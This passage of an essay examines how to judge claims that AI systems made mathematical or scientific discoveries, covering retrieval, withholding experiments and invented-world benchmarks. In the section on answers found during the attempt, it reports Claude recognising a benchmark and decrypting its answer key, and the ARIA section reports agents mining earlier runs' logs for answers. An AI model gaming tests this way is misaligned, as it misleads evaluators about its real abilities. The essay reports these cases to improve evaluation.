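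The objection fails when the claim is about the system or the method. "Our model can solve open problems in group theory for $200" implies a success rate and a cost, which both depend on the failures. Claims that one search method is better than another, or that AI saves mathematicians time, also depend on the failures. A company may leave such a claim unstated and rely on readers to infer it from a list of successes. The objection also fails if the only evidence for an experimental effect comes from the exploration that suggested it, because then the 64% calculation applies.

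Unreported failures also do harm even when the published result is sound. Other groups may spend money on an approach that has already failed many times elsewhere. People who later judge how difficult the problem is will not know that several strong systems could not solve it.

Reporting the number of failures takes much less effort than describing each one. In October, OpenAI published its total without the failed drafts. To estimate the success rate of a single attempt, readers would also need the number of attempts at each problem, which a harness can count automatically.

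## Retrieval: known results that appear new

A complete register of attempts would show how often a system failed, but not where its successful answers came from. If the system retrieved an existing solution, the answer is correct but not new, and it is weak evidence that the system can solve problems nobody has solved.

A claim of novelty can also be wrong without any retrieval, because a model may work out a known result from scratch, as people often do. Such a *rediscovery* adds nothing to the literature, but it shows that the model could solve the problem. Telling rediscovery from retrieval requires knowing what information the system had.

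### Four routes to an answer

| Route | What trace it leaves | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Often none, but sometimes wording, notation or a mistake shared with the source | The developer, by searching the training data |
| Live search | Search queries and opened pages in the tool log | Anyone with the complete log |
| Prompt or starter files | The text of the prompt and files | Whoever ran the system, and everyone else if they publish the material |
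| Private material from users | Chat records, file-access logs and perhaps copies in later training data | The company and the user together |

Training data is the hardest route to check. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and no record connects a sentence it writes to the documents that influenced it. A model can reproduce an argument without citing anyone, and any source it gives may be wrong. Outsiders can compare dates, because a model whose training ended before a proof existed cannot have learned it in training. This doesn't help with a fifty-year-old proof, and it can mislead if the author shared the proof in a lecture or online comment long before publishing it.

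A prompt can influence the outcome even if it contains no mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price tried batches of Erdős problems on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problems sound easier in their prompts. The new wording gave away no part of a solution, but someone who repeats the experiment with a plainer prompt may get a worse result.

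Private material can reach a model in two ways. A user may connect Claude to an email account or a shared folder, which lets it read the contents while working for that user. The company may also train a later model on the conversations, and the information could then influence work for other people. Settling a dispute requires both the user, who knows what they shared, and the company, which knows what happened to it.

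### From copying to combining

Suppose a model proves a theorem that nobody seems to have proved before. The proof may *copy* a published one, perhaps in different notation. It may *adapt* the proof of a similar theorem, for instance by replacing a fixed number with one that grows. Or it may *combine* several known techniques in a new way, as OpenAI's model did when it used algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture.

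Most research combines known techniques. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on Kenneth Ribet's earlier result that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, and nobody calls Wiles's proof retrieval for that reason. A researcher who knows the techniques still has to find a combination that works. A mathematician who knows 100 techniques can arrange five of them in 10 billion ways if repeats count, so picking one arrangement takes about 33 bits, by the same arithmetic as for search. Most arrangements make no sense, and an expert never considers them, but knowing which ones to ignore is part of the expertise.

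Copying is often hard to distinguish from adapting. Two proofs can share an idea but no sentences, so software that compares texts will miss the connection. Conversely, a proof can follow an older one almost line by line and differ only at the step nobody else could complete. Judges also need to know the closest earlier work, which may be in another field or language, or under another name. Proofs tend to look more obvious in hindsight than they were.

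Biologists have a similar argument about designed genomes. Samuel King and colleagues used a language model trained on DNA instead of words to generate working bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, compares this to training a model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking for a long poem that begins with the Mariner's opening line. By this analogy, the model mostly knows one poem. The comparison is a good reason not to call a genome new merely because no database contains that exact sequence. But making many random changes to a genome would usually destroy the virus, so a model that changes a genome in many places and still gets a working virus has learned something about which changes a virus can tolerate.

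### When "open" means that nobody had looked

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. He had marked the problems as open because he personally knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post.

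Bloom started his list of Erdős problems for his own use in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine, because Erdős had scattered his questions over more than a thousand papers and many letters. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the website went from open to solved. Some of the solutions were years old, and people had only just rediscovered or verified them.

Early on Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any person had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, which he said was his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the website to search the literature more carefully.

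The 1977 paper disproves the claim of novelty, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 retrieved the proof. The model may have learned Erdős's argument in training or found one of its own. Comparing the two proofs would help distinguish these cases. The same unusual construction in both would make retrieval more likely, while a quite different argument would suggest rediscovery.

Problem 397 had a less obvious precedent. It concerns the central binomial coefficients C(2*n*, *n*), which count the ways to choose half of 2*n* items. Erdős and his co-authors asked whether there are only finitely many cases in which one product of such numbers equals another, with no number used twice. An example is

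C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49) = C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50).

The first two factors on the left multiply to 5,544, and those on the right to 1,400. The ratio is 3.96, which is exactly how many times larger C(100, 50) is than C(98, 49). There are infinitely many such equations. For any whole number *a* from 2 upwards, let *c* = 8*a*² + 8*a* + 1, and then

C(2*a*, *a*) × C(4*a* + 4, 2*a* + 2) × C(2*c*, *c*) = C(2*a* + 2, *a* + 1) × C(4*a*, 2*a*) × C(2*c* + 2, *c* + 1).

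In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved an Erdős problem that turned out to have appeared in a past competition. A search for Erdős's name could easily miss the competition version, because organisers need not say where a question came from. Models train on large numbers of competition problems with solutions, so this one may well have been in the training data.

An unsuccessful search for earlier solutions is useful evidence that none exists, but not proof. Google DeepMind's sweep of 700 Erdős problems produced 13 correct answers to the intended questions. Quanta Magazine counted nine that already had solutions in the literature, one more than Feng and colleagues reported. Suppose the same proportion holds for a new batch of correct answers, and that a careful searcher finds an existing solution four times out of five. An answer for which the searcher finds no earlier solution still has a 31%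 chance of having one.

### Problem 728

Ten days after Barreto's Christmas post, he and Price had an answer to problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof and its history. The problem asks how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, provided that *a* and *b* are neither too small nor too close to *n*. The AI proof shows that, for infinitely many *n*, the excess can lie between any two chosen multiples of log *n*.

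The proof takes *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*. The condition then becomes that C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*), which one can check separately for each prime *p*. Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) equals the number of carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*. For example, 5 is 101 in binary. Adding it to itself produces two carries, and 2 divides C(10, 5) = 252 exactly twice.

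It is therefore enough to find an *m* that produces many carries for every prime, while none of the next *k* numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of any prime. Primes above 2*k* never make *m* unsuitable. For the smaller primes, the proof counts the unsuitable values of *m* between *M* and 2*M*. When *M* is large, there are too few of them to fill the interval, so a suitable *m* must exist.

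People contributed more to the question than to the proof. Barreto announced a first version of the proof on 4 January 2026, but the website's statement of the problem was vague, and forum members decided that he had answered only part of what Erdős probably meant. He then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the interpretation they had agreed on, and received a positive answer. Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, completed a proof in Lean on 6 January. People thought the extension depended on a forum member's mathematical observation until Barreto explained that it didn't.

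A forum member called KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems credited to AI, searched for an earlier solution to this one and found none, though there was closely related work. Solutions to another Erdős problem, published in a journal in 1968, show that for almost all *m*, the product (*m* + 1) × … × (*m* + *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*) when *k* is a small enough multiple of log *m*. Sothanaphan calls this close in spirit to the AI proof. It already implies the new theorem for small multiples of log *n*, since C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides that product. The AI proof extends the theorem to arbitrarily large multiples. The older result cannot be extended that far, because the statement about products stops holding for almost all *m* once *k* exceeds about 0.72 log *m*.

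In a 2015 paper, Carl Pomerance had also used carries to study which numbers divide C(2*m*, *m*). When forum members asked him about the AI proof, he replied on 11 January that modifying his argument should give a similar result, with the help of a lemma that also appears in the AI proof. He then wrote up the extension. An expert could get from the earlier work to the new theorem within days, so the step was probably short. However, Pomerance already knew that the theorem was true and that carries were enough to prove it.

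Problem 728 therefore falls somewhere between adapting and combining. If a mathematician had found the proof, it would count as modest but original research, and it seems fair to apply the same standard to AI. By 11 January, AI had also solved two related problems, 729 and 401, and people later noticed that modified versions of the same argument solve both.

### The enzyme system in giant viruses

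In mathematics, a published proof usually settles who was first. Biologists may study a system for years before publishing anything, so claims of novelty are harder to check in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system, and a biologist at the University of Copenhagen replied that his group had been studying it for four years.

The enzyme system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins and asked it to find new reverse transcriptase systems. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open further tasks. The search took 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million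 tokens. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

One report described a family of enzymes from jumbo phages, viruses with unusually large genomes that infect bacteria. An agent reading the DNA next to the gene for one of these enzymes wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. Each system consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a repeat. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind gene editing, but lacks the *cas* genes found near CRISPR repeats.

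Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist, says his group had been calling these systems "jumbotrons". In an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he says the overlap includes the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar proteins. His group had not published its findings, but he had discussed unpublished work with Claude, and extensions gave Claude access to parts of his Google Drive and his Slack messages. He says he cannot tell whether any of this influenced Anthropic's result. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), he did not allege deliberate copying.

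Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' input, and that its molecular biology team could not see such records. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* includes both this reply and Mestre's concerns. The reply about published work doesn't contradict Mestre, whose group had published nothing. The two sides disagree, or might disagree, about four separate questions.

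Dated drafts, messages and gene lists from Mestre's group could show what it knew about ART and when. Mestre says the group had known about the repeats for more than a year. *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes another scientist, Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes, as saying that "many of us know about these systems". If the records confirm Mestre's account, Claude was not the first to notice ART, though Anthropic may still have been the first to describe it publicly.

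To find out whether the group's data reached Claude, an outside auditor could check the training data for the word "jumbotron" in this sense, the group's gene lists and passages from its drafts. Finding them would show that Claude had been exposed to the work, but not that the exposure affected its result. Finding none would support Anthropic's denial. The auditor would also need the access logs to confirm that no agent in the search could open Mestre's files and that Anthropic's biologists had not read his conversations.

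The session transcripts offer some evidence for an independent discovery. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Each repeat is about 200 letters long and ordinary software can detect such patterns, so an agent that looked at the right stretch of DNA could have found them without inside information. But the transcripts cannot rule out that something learned in training made the agent more likely to look there. Rerunning the search with a model trained before the group began using Claude would be a better test.

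**How much did people direct the search?** Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mestre objects that Anthropic gave Claude a narrow brief and a dataset that experts had already computed. He would call the result AI-supported science, not an autonomous discovery, even if Claude had no help from his work. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's technical report separates the search, which ran without human intervention, from a later phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote the code. The full prompt and a dated record of every human instruction would show how much of the result came from each phase.

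**Is noticing a pattern a discovery?** MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* quotes a biologist's widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. This objection would stand even if nobody had seen ART before. Biologists already knew the enzyme, and the agents noticed the pattern around it. Anthropic's scientists then found that the cell reads the repeats out as separate short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these RNAs made up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But Constantin notes that the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or acts on these RNAs.

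Experiments can settle what the system does. Biologists could purify the enzyme and test whether it copies the short RNAs into DNA. They could also disable the enzyme, the partner gene or the repeats in a living phage and see what the phage can no longer do.

The history of CRISPR supports both sides of this argument. Japanese researchers reported the odd repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007, and gene editing followed in 2012. Most of the scientific work came after the first observation, yet it could not have started without someone noticing the repeats. Anthropic's evidence supports the claim that Claude noticed an uncharacterised system, provided the claim leaves open whether others had noticed it earlier.

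### Answers found during the attempt

An AI agent with web access can retrieve an answer that its model never saw in training. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Ziwen Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested agents on three widely used benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the question and its correct answer on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models. The agents often acknowledged this in their written reasoning. When Han and colleagues blocked the platform, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. The agents could still have found some answers on other websites.

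If that fall is in percentage points, the leaked answers raised the overall score by only about half a point. But when a claim is about a single solved problem, one retrieved answer can account for the whole result.

Anthropic found a related problem in March 2026, when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In nine cases, Claude came across answers that had leaked onto the web, for instance in research papers. In two others, it suspected it was being tested, identified the test, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Such cases are rare, but blocking a list of websites is a weak defence against an agent that looks for the answer key.

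Agents doing research should usually be free to read the literature, so a ban on searching would make the test unrealistic. FrontierMath Erdős instead gives every model the same offline library of papers. The library could still contain a forgotten solution, but people can search it afterwards, whereas the live web changes every day. Restricting a search engine to pages dated before a cutoff is less reliable, since authors may update an old page without changing its date.

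Web access also makes old successes hard to repeat. Giving problem 728 to an agent with web access today tests whether it can find Sothanaphan's explanation.

### Why finding old results is useful

A solution found in the literature can be valuable even when someone has wrongly announced it as a new proof. Before October 2025, a mathematician could have spent months on one of the ten problems for which GPT-5 found existing solutions. Updating the website prevents this and credits authors whose work people had forgotten. Keyword searches are bad at finding an answer in a paper that uses different terminology from the question, so a model that can do this is useful.

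Retrieval can also lead to new knowledge. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed medical papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reporting unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Neither group of papers cited the other. Swanson combined these published findings into a new hypothesis, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small clinical trial published in 1989 found a benefit for some patients.

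The same reasoning applies to ART if Mestre's group did find it first. Claude would still have taken less than a day to pick out a system that specialists considered worth years of study, and biologists could use such searches to decide what to examine next. That would be good evidence that Claude can find interesting systems in a large database, but not that it can find ones specialists have missed.

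Retrieval becomes a problem when people use it as evidence for a different ability. A company selling a research assistant can reasonably advertise how many forgotten solutions the assistant finds, and can measure this by hiding known papers in a large library and counting how many it recovers. If Weil had presented GPT-5's ten finds as the result of a literature search, Bloom would have had little reason to object.

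## Withholding information to test for discovery

Researchers can run an AI system again with some of its information missing to test whether it used an old source for a result or worked unaided. Searching for an old source is not enough, because the system may not have used the one researchers find, or may have used one they missed.

In a withholding experiment, researchers keep the data, the reward and the budget the same, remove one piece of information, and see whether the system still reaches the result. If it does, it didn't need that piece, and if it doesn't, the piece probably mattered. Once a result is public, anyone can search the literature for an existing answer, as KoishiChan did for Erdős problem 728. A withholding experiment tests whether the system needed that answer, but it requires access to the system and money for new runs.

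Each condition needs several runs, because one success with a hint and one failure without it may be due to chance. Three successes in three runs with the hint and none in three without it are better evidence. If the hint had no effect and three of the six runs succeeded, all three successes would be in the runs with the hint only 1 time in 20. Hints can also be redundant, so if the prompt and a starter file both give away the answer, deleting only one of them may change nothing.

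### Forty solved problems, with and without the web

In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) withheld published solutions from AI agents. They collected 12,151 records of research problems and built a benchmark of 200 mathematical problems, each with a statement in Lean. Ninety are still open. The other 110, called the rediscovery set, were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved by people or AI systems.

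The set is useful only if the solutions are recent. When Yao and colleagues reviewed an earlier version with 90 problems, they found that six had a wrong or outdated status. They removed one because its answer was already in the literature, and another because someone had refuted its supposed solution. The other four were on their open list but turned out to have solutions from 2026, including the question of whether ζ(5), the sum of 1/*n*⁵ over all positive whole numbers *n*, is irrational.

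Many of the Lean statements came from a public collection in which at least 35 files recorded the answer to a solved problem. Yao and colleagues also withheld those files from the agents, and in 47 files they rewrote comments that hinted at an answer.

They then tested seven models on 40 of the solved problems under three conditions, with one attempt of up to three hours per problem in each. In the closed-book condition, an agent had Lean and Python but no documents. In the second, it could also search literature published before 6 January 2026, a week before the earliest known solution. In the third, it could use the live web. Agents often gave up early, so Yao and colleagues ran every condition twice, once letting agents stop at any point and once prompting them to continue.

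| Model | Closed-book, free to stop | Closed-book, prompted to continue | Older literature, prompted to continue | Live web, prompted to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

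Most of the success with live web access was retrieval. Agents produced 181 solutions with it, 167 of them in attempts that had opened a published solution. For example, agents without the live web failed in all 28 attempts at Erdős problem 152, which a Google DeepMind system had already solved. With the live web, they succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts, each time after opening the problem's web page or forum thread, which links to the proof.

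Giving agents the older literature made no noticeable difference. Across all runs, they succeeded 28 times closed-book and 25 times with the older literature, so general background reading does not explain the jump. Three problems that people had solved with short constructions account for 44 of these 53 successes.

In a closed-book test, a model can still use what it learned in training. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 problems in the rediscovery set, and a later model from the same company may have trained on that work. Yao and colleagues therefore also report a stricter count for each model, which excludes problems that its company's models had solved and problems solved before its training data ended. By this count, GPT-6.1 Sol has four closed-book successes out of 15 eligible problems, down from seven successes in the full set.

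### Deleting a description

Gideoni and colleagues deleted expert hints from ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing prompt, but hints can also remain elsewhere. ShinkaEvolve includes its whole starter file in the prompt at every generation. *Discovery or Recall?*, an undated, anonymous web page, describes experiments in which this file twice revealed more than the experimenters had realised.

In one of them, ShinkaEvolve designed circuits for a simulated eight-qubit quantum computer to classify networks of eight nodes by whether they were connected. Each network was encoded as 28 yes-or-no features, one for every pair of nodes. Renaming the nodes does not affect whether a network is connected, so a good circuit can treat all eight qubits alike.

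The experimenters first stated in the prompt and starter file that each feature corresponds to a pair of qubits. GPT-5.6 Sol worked out that the records were probably networks, and in the 33rd generation it proposed a fully symmetric circuit. Its best circuit reached 96% accuracy on test data. When the experimenters removed the description, the same model produced no fully symmetric circuit in 80 generations, and its best circuit reached 90%.

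The experimenters attribute the difference to a single sentence, but the prompts they published differ by much more. The experimenters also removed the explanation of how the circuit receives its inputs and produces its answer. Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, missed the symmetry even with the description, and each model ran only once per version. If the description had no effect, a single success in six runs would still have a 50% chance of being one of the three with the description. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's explanation of its circuit begins with the 28 pairs, which makes it plausible that the description helped.

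Another task from the same page, classifying the quantum states of a ring of spins, failed as a test because even a circuit with no gates reached 100% accuracy. The structure that the experimenters were looking for could not improve on that score, so the scores could not guide the search towards it, and no circuit used it.

### Making remembered answers wrong

Removing a problem's name may not stop a model from recognising it. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their field. A model that still recognises the discovery can answer correctly from memory. Relabelling a problem can prevent this by changing which answer is correct.

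*Discovery or Recall?* includes an example based on tic-tac-toe. A circuit with nine qubits, one for each cell, classifies a position into one of three outcomes. A gate can join any three qubits, and eight of the 84 possible triples are winning lines. When the starter file listed these lines, all 916 three-qubit gates in the run lay on them. The experimenters then deleted the list and every mention of the game, and secretly shuffled the qubits. The lines still predicted the outcome as well as before, but they no longer matched the rows, columns and diagonals of an ordinary board.

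GPT-5.6 Sol guessed the game anyway. Over five generations it placed eight gates, all on lines of an ordinary board, which would have looked like a discovery if the board had not been shuffled. Only one of the eight was also on a line of the shuffled board. The circuits with these gates scored below the model's earlier best, and the search dropped them.

As a baseline for interpreting the other gates, a random triple is a winning line 9.5% of the time. But six of the eight lines followed hardware connections between qubits, so a model that simply preferred well-connected qubits would pick a winning line 27% of the time. The other two lines had no such connections, and a model could find them only by learning from its scores. None of the six runs with shuffled qubits found either of them, while the run with the list used both.

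That failure is weaker evidence than it seems. In the three runs with the least context, the models tried only 13, 24 and 7 different triples. Choosing the same numbers of triples at random would miss both hidden lines in all three runs about 30% of the time. The run with the list also used different models and more generations, so the experimenters did not keep the budget fixed.

Changing only the names allows a closer comparison. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an open model with 20 billion parameters on pairs of rival explanations, asking which one was a reinterpretation. One pair was dark energy and "grey dust" as explanations for why distant supernovae look faint. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names and in 48% with the names replaced, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The paper concludes that the model "behaves as though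 recalling rather than judging".

Their results also suggest another explanation. They had made up two of the five pairs, so the model had presumably never read about them, yet its accuracy on these pairs fell from 83% to 25% when the names changed. The names may have carried meaning that helped the model reason, or the replacements may have made the questions harder to understand. The model was right every time on the pair that set Einstein's theory against Lorentz's, with or without the names.

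### Models trained on old text

Some researchers withhold from a model everything written after a certain date. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in February 2026. He suggested training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915.

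The independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. He gave the model descriptions of physical observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the elevator thought experiment that later led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it usually failed.

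Such models are small. *GPT-1905*, a related model with a later cutoff, has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a modern counterpart on web text, using the same architecture and amount of compute.

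The model trained on modern text did better on standard tests than its twin trained on old text. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor transcription may explain some of the rest. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A model could therefore fail a test of discovery partly because its training text was badly transcribed.

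Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such models can arrive at later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation. So far they have reported a more modest test, in which models with no knowledge of digital computers tried to write short Python programs. Each model saw a few example functions and had 100 chances at each problem. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though larger models did better. The correct programs from the models trained on old text were all one-liners or small changes to an example. For instance, talkie saw a function that shifts letters forward by five places and changed a plus to a minus to produce the function that reverses the shift.

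Later knowledge is hard to keep out, because archives misdate documents and publishers add modern introductions to old books. An earlier version of talkie contained information about Roosevelt's New Deal, and the current one contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge talkie's answers while training it to hold conversations, which may have introduced modern ideas.

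*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks, with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest that later text got in. Poor answers about those events cannot show that the training text contains nothing later, because one modern footnote about curved space might help a model towards general relativity without improving its score on the test.

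Researchers can also test a modern model on work published after its training data ended. *InquiTree* (2026) compared agents on papers from before and after their models' cutoffs, and reports that the agents did worse on the later ones. Reliance on memory would explain this, but the later papers may also have been harder. *IdeaScientist* (2026) allowed retrieval only of papers from before 2026, and checked for memory by giving each of five models the titles of ten later papers. However, a model that cannot describe a paper from its title may still have learned the paper's main idea.

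### Altered laws and invented worlds

If researchers invent a law of nature, a model can't have learned it from a book. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench, a set of 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, in which a model runs simulated experiments and has to find the equation behind them. Each equation is an altered version of a known law. In an example from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), gravity weakens with distance raised to the power of 1.5 instead of 2.

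With GPT-4o-mini as its main model, the LLM-AutoSciLab system of Kabra and colleagues found the correct form of 67.6% of the laws. Because the laws had been altered, the system could not copy the whole answer, but much of the original law remains useful. Someone who assumes that the force depends on a power of the distance can find the exponent from two exact measurements. For example, doubling the distance divides the force by 2.83 if the exponent is 1.5, and by 4 if it is 2. LLM-AutoSciLab also uses PySR, a program that searches for equations that fit the data. Its score therefore reflects known physics, well-chosen experiments and equation search.

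When a test changes the laws of physics, an unaltered world is a useful control. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 14 base scenes that each change one law, plus a scene with ordinary physics. A model that also does badly in the ordinary scene may be bad at experimenting in general.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds, some with invisible particles or forces that change over time. An agent proposes several rounds of experiments, then submits an explanation and a program that implements the world's law. The best of eleven frontier models passed only half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed where they had to infer something hidden.

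In June 2026 the British research funding agency ARIA published *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), which tested models in five invented worlds with about five rules each. Every model had the same harness, three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In a world of causal relationships, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and those worlds had some rules that no model found.

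Rowstron and Chadha scored the models generously. They ran each model three times per world and kept the best run, so a model with a one-in-three chance of finding every rule in a single run would get full marks about 70% of the time. They also did not penalise wrong rules, so a model could guess without lowering its score. In early runs, some agents looked for answers in the logs of previous runs, until Rowstron and Chadha isolated the runs from each other.

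ARIA keeps the rules secret to prevent future models from training on them, so outsiders cannot judge how much they differ from real-world rules. ARIA itself raises the concern that worlds built with the help of AI models may suit those models.

### What a failure can mean

When a system fails without some information, the experiment may have removed something that any scientist would need. ARIA gives no scores for human scientists in its invented worlds, so it is hard to tell whether the missing rules were too difficult only for the models or for anyone with those instruments. In the circuit experiment without the description, the model received only the scores of its circuits and no data. A person in that position might never think of networks, but could still have tried treating all the qubits alike and noticed that the score rose.

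Historical cutoffs have the same problem. Einstein built general relativity on his own special relativity of 1905 and Hermann Minkowski's 1908 geometry of space and time. A model trained on text from before 1900 has neither, so it would have to rediscover both before it could build general relativity. Even with a cutoff of 1911, a model's failure to find the theory would be weak evidence that it lacks the ability, since nearly all physicists of the time had the same literature and did not find it either.

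Researchers can make failures easier to interpret by first confirming that the system succeeds when given all the information, then removing one item at a time. They should also check the ideas the system rejected, because it may have found the right one and failed to recognise it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports that models often generate better laws than the ones they select.

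Closed-book scores also depend on how much of their time budget agents use. In OpenFrontiers, agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models had three hours but ended most attempts within minutes. Prompting them to continue raised all three closed-book scores.

AI systems originally supplied the key mathematics for 27 of the 40 solved problems. Those systems had no published solution to retrieve, and may have been stronger or had much larger budgets. The low closed-book scores therefore show that these seven models rarely rediscover such results in three hours, not that the problems are beyond AI.

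## Insight and tests of transfer

Unlike withholding experiments, which take information away from a system, a transfer experiment adds the new idea and checks whether other problems become easier. Anyone can run a transfer experiment once the idea is public.

### Three accounts of insight

Psychologists use the word "insight" for a sudden change in how someone sees a problem. In one puzzle, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. Most people start by trying arrangements. *In Search of Insight* (Kaplan and Simon, 1990) reports that one graduate student spent 18 hours on the puzzle and filled 61 notebook pages. The puzzle is quick to solve once one thinks about colour. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain.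 Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe measured the suddenness of insight in 1987 by asking people every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution. The ratings rose gradually on algebra problems but hardly moved on insight puzzles until just before the answer. The feeling of sudden insight is a poor test for AI systems because nobody can check whether a model has it, and people's sudden ideas are sometimes wrong.

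Philosophers of science are more interested in whether someone grasps why something holds. Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, roughly one whose consequences they can see without exact calculation. Someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. James Woodward had earlier proposed that a good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions. The colour argument lets us do this for the chessboard when different squares are removed. Of the 2,016 ways to remove two squares, it rules out a covering in the 992 where the squares have the same colour. It doesn't settle the other 1,024, and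 Ralph Gomory needed a different idea to show that a covering always exists in those cases.

The Fields Medalist William Thurston described a third standard in a 1994 essay. Tao quotes his view that mathematicians should measure their success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". By this standard, an idea's value depends on what other people can do with it. The definition used here is similar, but it includes machines as well as people, and it replaces "more clearly" with "using fewer resources".

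### Is insight only efficient search?

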